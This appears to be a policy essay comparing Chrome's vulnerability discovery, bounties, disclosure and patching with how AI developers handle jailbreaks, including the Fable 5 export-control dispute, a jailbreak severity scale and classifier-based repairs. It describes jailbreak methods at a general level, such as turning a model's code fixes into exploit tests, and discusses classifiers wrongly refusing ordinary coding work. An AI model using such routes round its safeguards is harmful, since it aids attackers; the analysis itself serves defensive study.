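Chrome's security team began in 2023 by using language models to help fuzzers reach more of the code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). In 2024 it worked on giving models the tools that human researchers use, and in 2025 an AI agent called Big Sleep found bugs in the V8 engine and the graphics code. Early in 2026 the team built an agent around Google's Gemini model to search much more of Chrome. It later let the agent use other models and gave it a knowledge base that included Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code history.

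One of the flaws the agent found was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who controlled a renderer could have used it to trick the browser into reading files on the user's disk, which Chromium's designers built the browser kernel to block in 2008. Fuzzing, human review and a bounty programme had all missed the flaw during those years.

The two Chrome versions Google released in June 2026 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). That is an average of 536 per version, up from 45. Google announced another 327 fixes with Chrome 152 in August. The release notice lists six critical flaws that Google itself reported within five days in late May, five of them use-after-free errors.

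Other companies' figures are mixed. *Завдяки штучному інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July update and cited its own use of AI as one reason, while an independent count of Apple's fixes showed no comparable jump. Apple's products may have had fewer flaws to find, or Apple may have searched less hard, and a count of fixes can't show which.

Outsiders can also use AI to find weaknesses. XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools, used an OpenAI model to develop a full exploit chain for Chrome in six days, and Google paid it $250,000 (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). The people DeSombre Bernsen interviewed in 2025 had estimated that a single zero-day exploit would take at least six months. One case from a specialist company doesn't show that this speed is typical, but browser makers can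 hardly assume that only companies that report their exploits can match it.

### Whether searching uses up the flaws

Finding and fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) whether this is usually so. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A patch tells attackers where the flaw was, and many users install patches late. Publishing a fix therefore exposes those users to attacks that might never have happened.
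2. The exposure is worth it if attackers would soon have found the same flaw themselves, or if each fix noticeably reduces the number of flaws left.
3. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, two people searching separately will seldom find the same one, and removing a few makes little difference.
4. In a public database of vulnerabilities, Rescorla found no clear evidence that the rate of discovery fell as programs aged.

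In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied. They found some evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but slowly. The median old flaw went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

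The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart calculated that an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile. Trey Herr and colleagues estimated a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). Using bug reports for products including Chrome, Firefox and Android, they estimated that 15–20% of vulnerabilities were independently rediscovered within a year.

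The two estimates may both be right. Bounty hunters search the same popular products with similar tools and compete for the same rewards, so they should find the same bugs as each other more often than they find those held by a secretive group that chooses its own targets. For a browser maker worried about spies, RAND's lower figure is probably more relevant, and it is discouraging because someone who holds one secret exploit would have about a 94% chance of still having it a year later.

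Chrome's 2026 figures change how the older evidence looks. If Google had estimated the number of remaining flaws from its 45 fixes per version, it would have been badly wrong, because the number of fixes depended on how well people could search. The slow decline in OpenBSD could partly have the same explanation. Searching may use up the flaws that a given method can find, until a better method finds more.

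There is no clear sign yet that Google's AI tools have run out of bugs to find. Four later releases, from August to October, contained between 230 and 353 fixes each. All four had fewer fixes than June's average, as expected if June's releases had cleared a backlog, but the last had the most of the four. Google also keeps improving its tools and adding new code.

AI could still make defensive searching more worthwhile by increasing the overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find. Suppose an attacker holds one flaw out of 1,000 that are equally easy to find. A maker that fixes 100 at random has a 10% chance of removing the attacker's flaw. If both sides use similar models, which find similar mistakes, the maker's 100 are much more likely to include it. The advantage then goes to whoever searches first and most thoroughly, and a browser's maker can run its tools on new code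 before anyone else has the finished product.

### Whether jailbreaks run out

The number of mechanisms behind jailbreaks matters more than the number of jailbreaks. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks alone allow more than 100 million combinations, and attackers can invent more, but many combinations work for the same underlying reason.

As a simplified example, suppose every jailbreak combines six of 67 techniques, which allows just under 100 million combinations. Suppose also that a jailbreak fails if the developer has neutralised any of its six techniques.

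| Techniques neutralised | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 2% |

A defender could realistically repair 30 mechanisms, but not 98 million jailbreaks one at a time. About 2.3 million combinations would still be left, and an attacker needs only one that works. The example also overstates how much the repairs help, because an attacker can drop a technique that no longer works.

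A repair achieves more if it covers the mechanism behind an attack, not only the reported example. The evidence conflicts on whether developers can do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more attacks on GPT-5.6 like the ones OpenAI had just blocked.

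Defenders are less likely to deplete the supply of weaknesses in AI systems than in software, for two reasons. First, fixing a memory error removes it for good unless somebody reintroduces it, whereas retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Second, most of a browser's code survives from one version to the next, so old fixes remain useful, but a new model can behave quite differently from the last, as Grok 4.5 did in FAR.AI's test. Progress on classifiers carries over more easily, because a developer can train the next classifier on attacks already collected.

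Rescorla's main objection, however, hardly applies to a hosted model. The developer applies fixes on its own servers, so attackers can't target users who are late to update. Finding a jailbreak can therefore benefit the developer even if it barely reduces the number left to find, provided that attackers might have found the same one.

A developer can estimate how many mechanisms remain by having two teams search separately. If the teams find *a* and *b* mechanisms, with *m* in common, a standard estimate of the total is

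*N* ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

A developer can estimate how many attack mechanisms exist by having two teams search separately and comparing what they find. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If the teams find 20 and 15 mechanisms, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30, of which they have found 25 and about five remain. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 300, and they have found only 34 of them. The true total is usually higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Duplicate reports in a bounty programme allow a similar estimate, as long as the developer records which mechanism each report used.

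### Bounties for browsers and models

Google pays more for a Chrome flaw the further it gets an attacker. In 2026 it paid $10,000 for a use-after-free error in the site isolation code, $25,000 for a critical one in the graphics code and $250,000 for XBOW's complete chain. The largest payment was a sixth of what the broker Crowdfense offered for a desktop Chrome chain in 2024. Google concedes that brokers may pay more, but it offers public credit, contact with its engineers and the assurance that nobody will use the bug against dissidents. It refuses to reward anyone who reports through a broker.

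Rewards for jailbreaks are smaller. Anthropic raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 to $25,000 in 2025. That summer, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to do it with several.

Anthropic also ran a public contest in February 2025, in which anyone could attack a demonstration version of its classifiers and try to get through eight weapons questions. Over five days, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, so most of them must have come for reasons other than money.

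At $150 an hour, $25,000 pays for about 167 hours of an expert's work. But if five equally good teams compete and only the first gets paid, each team's expected payment covers 33 hours. That is still more than the roughly seven hours the UK AI Security Institute needed for its biology jailbreak in 2025. So payments of this size don't look hopelessly low for experts, though they would look low if safeguards became as hard to break as Chrome.

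The rules are the bigger difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find jailbreaks professionally and so have an interest in freer rules, compared the developers' programmes in August 2026. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

| | Chrome flaws | Weapons jailbreaks (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Hacking jailbreaks on Fable 5 |
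|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| Payment | $250,000 for a full chain in 2026 | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | None |
| Publication | Google opens most reports 14 weeks after the fix | Only with the developer's consent, even after a fix | Once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | Makers of Chromium-based products get access after the fix | Unclear | Allowed |

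The weapons column includes OpenAI's 2026 programme for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's agreement bars participants from disclosing any prompts, answers or findings, so they can't tell anyone how well the model resisted attacks. Some researchers said publicly that they would not sign it.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Google's exclusion contrasts sharply with its approach to Chrome. The company argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Researchers can use those buttons to report a single bad answer, but not to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that xAI sent only an automated reply.

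### Publishing a jailbreak or keeping it secret

Software engineers have mostly settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder may publish. Without a deadline, makers could keep flaws secret forever and would have little reason to hurry. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to all the affected makers and coordinated the timing between them since 1988.

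If a flaw affects only one hosted model, the secrecy period could be short, since the developer doesn't have to wait for users to install an update. But a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models stays dangerous until each of them has acted, and if it works on an open-weight model, no repair can reach the copies people have already downloaded. That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompts much longer than browser makers withhold bug details. Developers have much less reason to hide how many jailbreaks people have found, how serious they were or how long the repairs took, since none of that helps an attacker much.

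Complete secrecy also makes claims about jailbreaks hard to verify. One claim from July 2026 is that a withheld jailbreak method works on all the leading models. This could well be true, given how often testers have found universal jailbreaks. But outsiders can't test a method they haven't seen, and "works" could mean one mildly improper answer or a full set of weapon instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would test a jailbreak, tell every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish statistics on how serious the jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool depends on developers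 choosing to respond.

### Grading by what the attacker gains

Chromium's engineers grade a flaw by what an attacker could do with it. A flaw that lets a web page run code with all the user's permissions is normally graded critical. If the code can run only inside the sandbox, the flaw is normally graded high. Flaws that reveal limited information or need unlikely conditions get lower grades. The person reporting a flaw doesn't have to demonstrate the worst outcome, because engineers can usually work out from its location what an attacker could reach through it.

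Browser flaws can be graded this way because the browser has internal boundaries, and a flaw is more serious the more of them it lets an attacker cross. A chatbot has no such boundaries inside it, so someone grading a jailbreak has to judge how useful the answers are, which depends partly on what the attacker could get elsewhere.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

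| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers greatly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for a single vulnerability | Works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

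The points add up to a provisional grade, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a fix is unlikely soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's grade can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it, because other models can now do the same thing.

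The scale adds up points from four criteria, so a secret, laborious jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one devastating attack can get a low grade because it scores high on only one of them. Reviewers can correct this by raising the grade, but the result then depends on their judgement rather than the scale. The problem would be worse for biological weapons, which the draft doesn't cover, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

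### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

The draft scale came out of a dispute over one jailbreak. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to selected partners.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to use either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official added that the government had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release, and wanted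 the model locked down until it had strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon and the jailbroken model as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, with some manual work.

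Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because it gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Moussouris went further and considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work that a developer could not remove without making the model worse at fixing bugs. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected to the ban, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

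There are reasons to take the jailbreak more seriously. Schneier (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the safeguards were meant to prevent help with cyberattacks and that someone got around them almost immediately. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable should refuse, which includes developing exploits, and the demonstration code looks at least close to that. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the code.

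The comparison with weaker models is also incomplete, because it shows that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless but not what else the same method could have produced. Amazon's researchers tried the method on flaws that many models can find, so the results could hardly have revealed an ability unique to Fable. A better test would have used code whose flaws only Mythos had been able to find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe a test of this kind. Chromium's engineers would not rate a browser flaw that let a page cross the sandbox as minor just because the demonstration had read only a harmless file.

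The jailbreak was probably minor, judging by the published evidence. It was narrow and took manual work, and thousands of hours of testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. But nearly all of that evidence came through Anthropic. That includes the favourable opinion of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which Anthropic says found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

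The Commerce Department never published its own severity grade. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls. His statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

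By then Anthropic had added its classifier against Amazon's method. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's assessment was right, the jailbreak would have scored CJS-0, yet because of it users lost access for almost three weeks and then had more of their ordinary work blocked. Having the scale in June might not have prevented this, because the government would still have had to trust Anthropic's tests or run its own.

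## Repairing weaknesses quickly

In the month that Fable 5 went offline, Google repaired more than a thousand flaws in Chrome while people kept using it. Google had spent years shortening the process that turns a bug report into an updated browser. A developer that hosts its own model can skip the slowest steps in that process, but repairs to a model are much less likely to last.

### From a report to an updated browser

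Google divides the life of a security bug into five steps: someone finds it, the team triages it, an engineer fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. *Triage* means deciding whether a report is genuine, how serious the flaw is and who should handle it.

In 2009, an on-duty engineer called the "security sheriff" triaged the flaws and assigned each one to a colleague. The repair was often as simple as adding a missing check on the size of a value, though some flaws needed much larger changes.

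Testing was often the slow step in releasing a fix, because a change to a browser can break websites unexpectedly. After every change, Chrome's developers ran more than 10,000 tests inherited from WebKit, the project that supplied much of the renderer, and thousands of their own. They also ran ChromeBot, a group of virtual machines that opened a million websites in a new build and checked for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Skipping these tests would have saved time on one fix but could have made users slower to install later ones, because people tend to put off updates after a bad one.

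Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them silently. Google's servers at first offered a new version to only a fraction of the browsers that checked, so that a faulty release would reach few people before the team noticed. In a comparison that used Google's server logs and excluded Internet Explorer, Chrome moved most of its users to a new version faster than the other browsers did.

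Google still releases Chrome in stages. Sista (2026) announced in *Early Stable Update for Desktop* on 2 December that Chrome 159 had gone to a small percentage of Windows and Mac users.

Triaging a Chrome bug report used to take a person between 5 and 30 minutes, and sometimes longer, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). By March 2026, outsiders had already sent Google more reports than in all of 2025. Software now reproduces each bug on isolated machines, estimates its severity and passes it to the right developers, according to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*. AI systems also draft fixes and write tests, which engineers then review.

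### How long Chrome's repairs take

Google's release notices give the date of each report, so anyone can work out how long each repair took to reach the public. Five notices from October and November 2026 list 27 flaws that Google rated critical.

| Release notice | All security fixes | Critical flaws | Shortest time from report to release | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 6 October | 247 | 4 | 6 days | 16.5 days | 83 days |
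| Google, 20 October | 353 | 6 | 5 days | 14 days | 17 days |
| Google, 27 October | 52 | 4 | 10 days | 13 days | 20 days |
| Google, 3 November | 213 | 7 | 26 days | 34 days | 56 days |
| Google, 17 November | 204 | 6 | 22 days | 33 days | 63 days |

The median for all 27 is 25 days. The notices omit flaws that Google had not yet fixed, so the typical time may be longer. The two November versions look slower, but that could be because their flaws were harder to repair.

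Google can move much faster when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It fixed November's exploited XML flaw in three days, over a weekend. The same update fixed another use-after-free error in the XML code, which a researcher had reported 28 days earlier and Google did not list as exploited. This order of priority seems sensible, because a hurried fix may break something, and a few more weeks of testing usually do little harm while a flaw is still secret.

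### The patch gap

Chrome is largely open source, so each fix becomes public as soon as the developers make it (Lilly, 2026, *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates*). Google keeps the bug report closed for up to about 14 weeks (Chromium, *Chrome Security FAQ*), but an attacker can compare the code before and after the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who do not have the update yet.

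The *patch gap* is the time between when a fix appears in the public code and when users' computers install it. An *n-day* is an exploit for a flaw that already has a published fix, where *n* is the number of days since the fix. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that n-days are "much more accessible to bad actors" than zero-days, since attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

In 2019, researchers at Exodus Intelligence pointed out two occasions when attackers could have exploited Chrome's patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Google began to release fixes for serious flaws every two weeks, and the median gap fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, according to TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*. In 2023, Google moved to weekly security updates, which it estimated would deliver fixes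 3.5 days sooner on average, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*.

That estimate follows from simple arithmetic. If fixes become ready at random times, each waits on average for half the interval between releases:

- 7 days if releases are two weeks apart
- 3.5 days if they are weekly
- 1.75 days if they come twice a week

In July 2026, Google announced a trial of two security releases a week, because AI was helping attackers analyse fixes more quickly. By the arithmetic above, this saves only another 1.75 days. If a user takes five days to restart the browser, the average gap falls from 8.5 days to 6.75, or by about a fifth. Getting the same user to restart after 2.5 days would save more.

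Google also started releasing complete new versions of Chrome more often. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) write in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* that these had come out every four weeks since 2021. Since Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026, they have come out every two weeks. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) argue in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that this narrows the patch gap and that smaller versions make it quicker to find which change broke something. Companies that can't keep up with this schedule can use an edition that gets new versions less often, but Google advises most of them against it.

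The new versions have mostly kept to the schedule, with Chrome 156, 157 and 158 released two weeks apart. Google also released updates between versions on 27 October, 9 November and 11 November, the last of which contained 83 fixes (Arntz, 2026, *Google pushes second Chrome update this week*). That makes at least six desktop security updates in the four weeks to 17 November, and gaps in the version numbers suggest one or two more, so the pace was between one and two updates a week.

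**Restarts.** Arntz notes that people who never close their browser can fall behind on updates, and more frequent updates mean more restarts. On Macs, Chrome 150 can restart itself when it is running with no windows open, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding so many Chrome security flaws*. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace background processes such as renderers one at a time while the browser runs. *Chrome gets “live patching”* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that this depends on Chrome's division into processes. Chromium adopted that division for containment, but it may also make repairs faster. Google has given no date for dynamic patching.

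Chrome includes about 1,700 components from other projects by Chromium's count, or more than 2,300 by Help Net Security's. When one of those projects publishes a fix, Chrome's users are exposed until Google imports it, so Google is moving the components to automatic updates. Users of other browsers built on Chromium must also wait for those browsers to import the fix from Chromium.

### The same steps for a jailbreak

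If a tester reports a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to answer questions about weapons, the developer goes through much the same steps as Google but has trouble with different ones.

| Step | Browser flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reproduce the error and work out what an attacker gains | Repeat the jailbreak and judge how useful the answers are |
| Repair | Correct the code | Retrain a classifier or the model |
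| Testing | Check that websites still work | Check that harmless requests still get answers |
| Release | Send a new version to every computer | Change the developer's own servers |
| Restart | Wait for each user | None |

The last two rows show a large advantage for the model's developer. Once the new classifier is running, every user's next message goes through it, including the attacker's. The developer doesn't have to publish the repair, so an attacker can study it only by sending more prompts. Developers often keep older models available to business customers, though, and the repair has to cover those models too.

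An AI developer can also act before a repair is ready, whereas Google can't take Chrome off people's computers while it works on a fix. The developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or send all requests on a subject to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology.

Testing a fix is harder for an AI model than for a browser, because the harmless requests most likely to be wrongly blocked are the ones that resemble the attack. Anthropic deployed its classifier against Amazon's method within 18 days of the government's order, somewhat faster than Chrome's median time to repair a critical flaw. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its newest model was offline. The classifier caused more false positives in ordinary coding.

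False refusals add up if the developer answers every jailbreak with another classifier. The final design by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If 20 classifiers each refused that much and their errors were independent, together they would refuse 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. A service with 100 million requests a day would then refuse nearly a million of them daily. Retraining one classifier on all the known jailbreaks should avoid much of this, provided the developer retests it on harmless requests each time.

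### Learning from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak, and not only the reported prompt, from very few examples. The method has three steps:

1. The developer collects one or a few examples of the new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many similar ones for other harmful requests, which the researchers call *jailbreak proliferation*.
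3. The developer uses these to train or adjust a defence.

Peng and colleagues compared five defences. The best one retrained an input classifier on jailbreaks that a language model wrote to resemble observed ones. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further attacks of those types by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. The results depended on how many jailbreaks the language model wrote and how good they were.

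If a jailbreak had worked on 48% of attempts, a 240-fold reduction would bring that to 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction would bring it to 3.2%. A success rate of 0.2% would stop most attackers. At 3.2%, someone using a slightly different variant would need about 31 independent attempts on average to succeed, which would slow them down but hardly stop them.

These results are from 2024, and the researchers chose the variants in advance. Nobody adapted an attack to the repaired classifier. The factor of 15 is unlikely to hold against someone who does, given the experiments of Nasr and colleagues.

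The general method is still in use, and Anthropic also trains its classifiers on generated examples. But developers have published little about how well their repairs work against variants of an attack. Anthropic's reported success rate of over 99% applies only to Amazon's method, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more attacks like the ones OpenAI had blocked on GPT-5.6.

### Whether models are easier to repair

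Hosted models are easier to update than browsers, but not necessarily easier to repair. Retraining a classifier to block a jailbreak, unlike correcting a memory error, may leave close variants that still work, and the attacker may soon find one.

Suppose an attacker starts to look for a new jailbreak only when the old one fails. If the search takes *S* hours, and the developer takes *R* hours to notice and repair each jailbreak, the attacker has a working one for this share of the time:

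*R* ÷ (*R* + *S*)

In 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in biology. If the developer takes three days to repair each jailbreak, an equally skilled attacker who searches constantly has a working one 91% of the time. If repairs take seven hours, the attacker still has one 50% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the developer would have to repair each jailbreak within 47 minutes, or keep the three-day repairs and make each search take 648 hours. These percentages are too low for an attacker who finds several jailbreaks in advance.

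Fast repairs alone will not protect a model if attackers can easily find new jailbreaks. A repair that covers the whole mechanism behind a jailbreak protects the model better than a quick one, because it also makes the next jailbreak take longer to find.

The same formula gives a better result for browsers, as long as someone notices the attack. Suppose a new exploit takes six months to build, the shortest estimate DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave, and the old one stops working ten days after Google hears of it. The attacker then has a working exploit about 5% of the time. But the RAND Corporation found that secret exploits for all kinds of software lasted 6.9 years on average. If *R* is 6.9 years, the share is 93%, and repairing the flaw a few days faster barely changes it. A model's developer should be able to notice attacks much sooner, since every attempt passes through its servers.

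Developers of open-weight models lose even the advantage in updating, because they can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Browser makers can't recall old versions either, but most people running an old browser would be glad to update. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old files on purpose and can keep exploiting weaknesses that the new version fixes.

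Hijacking is different, because a company that runs an agent on an open-weight model wants the repair. But it still has to find out about the new version, test it and install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the two versions in private, so the company has a patch gap much like Chrome's.

### When the finder cannot ship the fix

Google searches Chrome for flaws, repairs them and sends out the update, so it can coordinate these steps. Most open-source software has no such arrangement. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

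The count may understate the repairs, since some reports were presumably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, a backlog is easy to understand, because just triaging the 4,866 reports at Google's old rate of 5 to 30 minutes each would take about 400 to 2,400 hours, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Google is giving $12.5 million to a project that supports them, according to Help Net Security.

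In Chrome, by contrast, half of the fixes for 17 critical flaws reported by Anthropic researcher Xinyang Ge reached the public within 16 days. Those 17 were among the 27 critical flaws in the five release notices, and Google credited Claude's help on eight of the 17. The notices leave out any of Ge's reports that were still open, so the comparison with the ledger is not fair. But it suggests that repair is limited more by a shortage of people and machinery than by the quality of what AI finds.

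Model developers could build up a similar backlog if they expand their bounty programmes or set AI agents to attack their own models. If 50 reports arrive each week and the team can handle 40, 520 jailbreaks will be waiting after a year, each known to at least one person outside the team. Grouping reports by mechanism would help, since one repair may then resolve a dozen of them.

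## Stopping repeat attackers among very many users

Before developers fix a jailbreak, they can still try to stop the people who use it. Browser makers rarely have this option, because attackers can practise on their own copy of a browser. With a hosted model, most failed attempts reach the developer's servers. Timm and colleagues did not test attack methods that adjust to the model's responses. Those methods should leave the most traces, because they query the live model repeatedly.

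The developer then has to find those attempts among everyone else's requests, without punishing too many innocent people.

### Safe Browsing's list of dangerous sites

The closest thing browsers have to a ban is Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people before they open a site known for malware or phishing. In 2009 it worked in three steps:

1. The browser regularly downloaded a list of short fingerprints of dangerous addresses. Each fingerprint was the first 32 bits of a 256-bit code computed from the address.
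2. The browser compared the address of each page with this list.
3. If a fingerprint matched, the browser asked the server for the full codes that began with it, and compared the whole code before warning the user.

Short fingerprints save space but cause false alarms. There are about 4.3 billion possible fingerprints, so if the list held a million, roughly one harmless address in 4,300 would match by chance. The full comparison removes practically all of these errors. The browser also protects privacy by contacting the server only after a match and never sending it a list of the pages someone visits.

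Safe Browsing could not detect every malicious page, and in January 2009 a human error marked every site on the web as dangerous. Site owners who had removed malware could use Google's tools to get their sites taken off the list.

A model developer can copy the second check and the route for appeals, but not the privacy, because it has to read requests to answer them. It also has to judge the person asking, whereas a page that installs malware is dangerous no matter who opens it.

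### A million false alarms

Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom one in a million is malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Malicious users | Harmless users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by one check | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 980 | about 1,000 | 49.5% |
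| Flagged by three independent checks | 970 | about 1 | 99.9% |

With one check, only about one flag in a thousand identifies a real attacker. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take an employee 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. Banning everyone flagged would cut off a million innocent people to stop 990 attackers. Catching every attacker would hardly change these proportions. For half the flags from a single check to be right, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

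As with layered safeguards, the second check helps this much only if the two checks fail independently. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the innocent users flagged by the first, 500,000 innocent people would still be flagged. A check that uses different information, such as whether the account shares a payment card with banned accounts, should do better.

The number of users does not affect the share of flags that are correct. A service with a million users and the same error rates would flag about one attacker and 1,000 innocent people, which is just as bad a ratio. But a small team could review 1,000 cases by hand, while no team could review a million.

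All these error rates are invented. Developers' threat reports describe attackers who were caught, so they can't tell anyone what share escaped.

### Counting repeated attempts

A persistent attacker differs from a curious user mainly by trying again. Suppose everyone sends 100 requests a month, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Each of the 1,000 attackers makes 20 attempts a month, and the classifier flags only half of them. The developer acts when an account reaches a certain number of flags.

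| Flags needed in a month | Harmless users caught | Attackers caught | Share of cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 150,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 70 | 994 | 93% |

This classifier misses half of all attempts, but a rule that requires five flags in a month still catches nearly every attacker. It catches very few innocent people because random errors rarely flag the same person that many times.

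But many of the classifier's errors are not random. Suppose a million of the users are toxicologists, security researchers and others whose work resembles an attack, and the classifier flags 5% of their requests. About 564,000 of them would reach five flags in a month, and only one in 570 users who reached that threshold would be an attacker. Most of the people wrongly caught by a rule for repeated behaviour would therefore be specialists. The developer could reduce these errors by counting only flagged requests that reword an earlier refused request, since a chemist at work is more likely to ask a series of different questions.

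The developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. It might send an account's risky requests to a weaker model after three flags, and ban the account only after a person has reviewed the case. Giving a chemist a weaker answer by mistake does them much less harm than banning them by mistake.
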